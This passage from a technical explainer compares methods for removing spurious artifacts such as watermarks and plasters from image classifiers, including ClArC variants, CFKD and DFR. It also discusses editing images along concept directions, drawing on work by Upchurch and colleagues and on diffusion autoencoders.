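| Projective ClArC | 78.6% | 74.4% | 81.5% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
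| Right Reason ClArC | 79.6% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.1% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

CFKD was best on six of the nine versions and second on two. It is the only one of the five methods that works by changing pictures, so pixel space is not always the worse place for a correction. Its generator could produce whole new faces or tissue samples, which is far more than pasting a watermark. CFKD also had information that the other methods lacked, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on a balanced version of the data. It took the most computing time, while Projective ClArC usually needed only a minute or two of training.

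CFKD's one clear failure was on the hospital's colour cast with one rare combination. Average accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers inspected the generated images but couldn't find the cause, partly because judging such tissue images takes expert knowledge.

Projective ClArC improved the average on every version, but some of the gains were small. On smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark and one rare combination, it raised the average from 59.4% to 65.6%, but the worst combination still reached only 14.3%, compared with 65.4% under the gradient penalty.

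DFR's poor results partly reflect the design of the comparison. Its inventors recommend retraining on images the network hasn't seen, but the comparison used images from the original training set so that all methods had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all of these images correctly, which left almost no errors to learn from.

Choosing the settings was a more general problem. With only two validation images in a rare combination, one image changes that combination's accuracy by 50 points and the overall average by 12.5. A search through many layers, CAVs and penalty strengths will then often pick a setting that got those two images right by luck. For the follicles, projection with an SVM's CAV did best on the validation images and reached 76.6% on the test images. A pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%.

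This hurt the gradient penalty most. When the researchers replaced the true artifact labels with labels from SpRAy, its result on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, which is worse than no correction. On background brightness with two rare combinations, its result rose from 79.6% to 86.8%, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. Differences of a few points between methods in this study therefore mean little. The ranking also comes from a single network design, tested with one artifact at a time and two classes.

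The plasters in ISIC 2019 are a harder case than these, because the dataset has no melanomas with plasters. DFR and Group DRO can't be used as designed when a combination of class and concept has no examples. The ClArC methods can, because a CAV needs images from only one class, some with the plaster and some without. CFKD can also work in principle, because it creates the missing images. With any of these methods, the investigator would still need melanomas with real or pasted plasters to choose the settings and measure the result.

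### Editing pictures through a direction

Image editing gives another kind of evidence about concept directions, because people can look at the result. If researchers move a face's activations along a "smile" direction, turn them back into a picture, and see the same person smiling, the direction captures much of what a smile changes.

Adding or removing a concept along a direction in pixel space gives poor results. Averaging a strip that has a bright spot at pixel 40 with one that has it at pixel 60 gives two spots of half the brightness, instead of one spot at pixel 50. Similarly, subtracting the average unsmiling face from the average smiling face leaves a blurred patch around the mouth, and adding that patch puts the same faint smile on every face, whatever the shape of its mouth.

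In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2017) edited faces using the activations of a VGG network trained on ImageNet. For a given face, they took similar faces with and without the desired attribute and subtracted the average activations of those without it from the average activations of those with it, which gave a vector *w*. They added a multiple of *w* to the original face's activations, then adjusted the image's pixels step by step to bring its activations close to this target, with a penalty on noisy images. The method could add a smile or glasses, or make a face look older, although nobody had trained the network to edit faces.

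This is good evidence that differences of averages are more meaningful in deep layers than in pixels. It is weaker evidence that each concept has a single direction, because *w* comes from faces similar to the one being edited and so varies from face to face. The faces were also aligned, which removes most of the variation in position that makes plasters difficult.

Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues introduced a more recent approach, the diffusion autoencoder, in 2022. One network compresses a picture into a vector and another learns to rebuild the picture from it, so the second network can decode the edited vector directly. Pahde and colleagues note that researchers have used CAVs in such models to turn unsmiling faces into smiling ones.

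A realistic result doesn't prove that the direction represents only one concept, because the decoder has learned to produce convincing faces. Side effects are more informative. In the work by Erogullari and colleagues, for example, the original "necktie" direction also produced moustaches and glasses.

The same test could show what a plaster CAV represents in the skin-lesion classifier. VGG-16 has no decoder, but one could add the CAV to the activations for a melanoma image and then, as Upchurch and colleagues did, search for pixels that produce the new activations. If a plaster appeared beside an unchanged lesion, that would support reading the CAV as a plaster direction. If the lesion started to look like a benign mole, the CAV would contain real diagnostic evidence that a correction should not remove. The search might also produce only faint noise that gives the right activations, which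 would make the test inconclusive.
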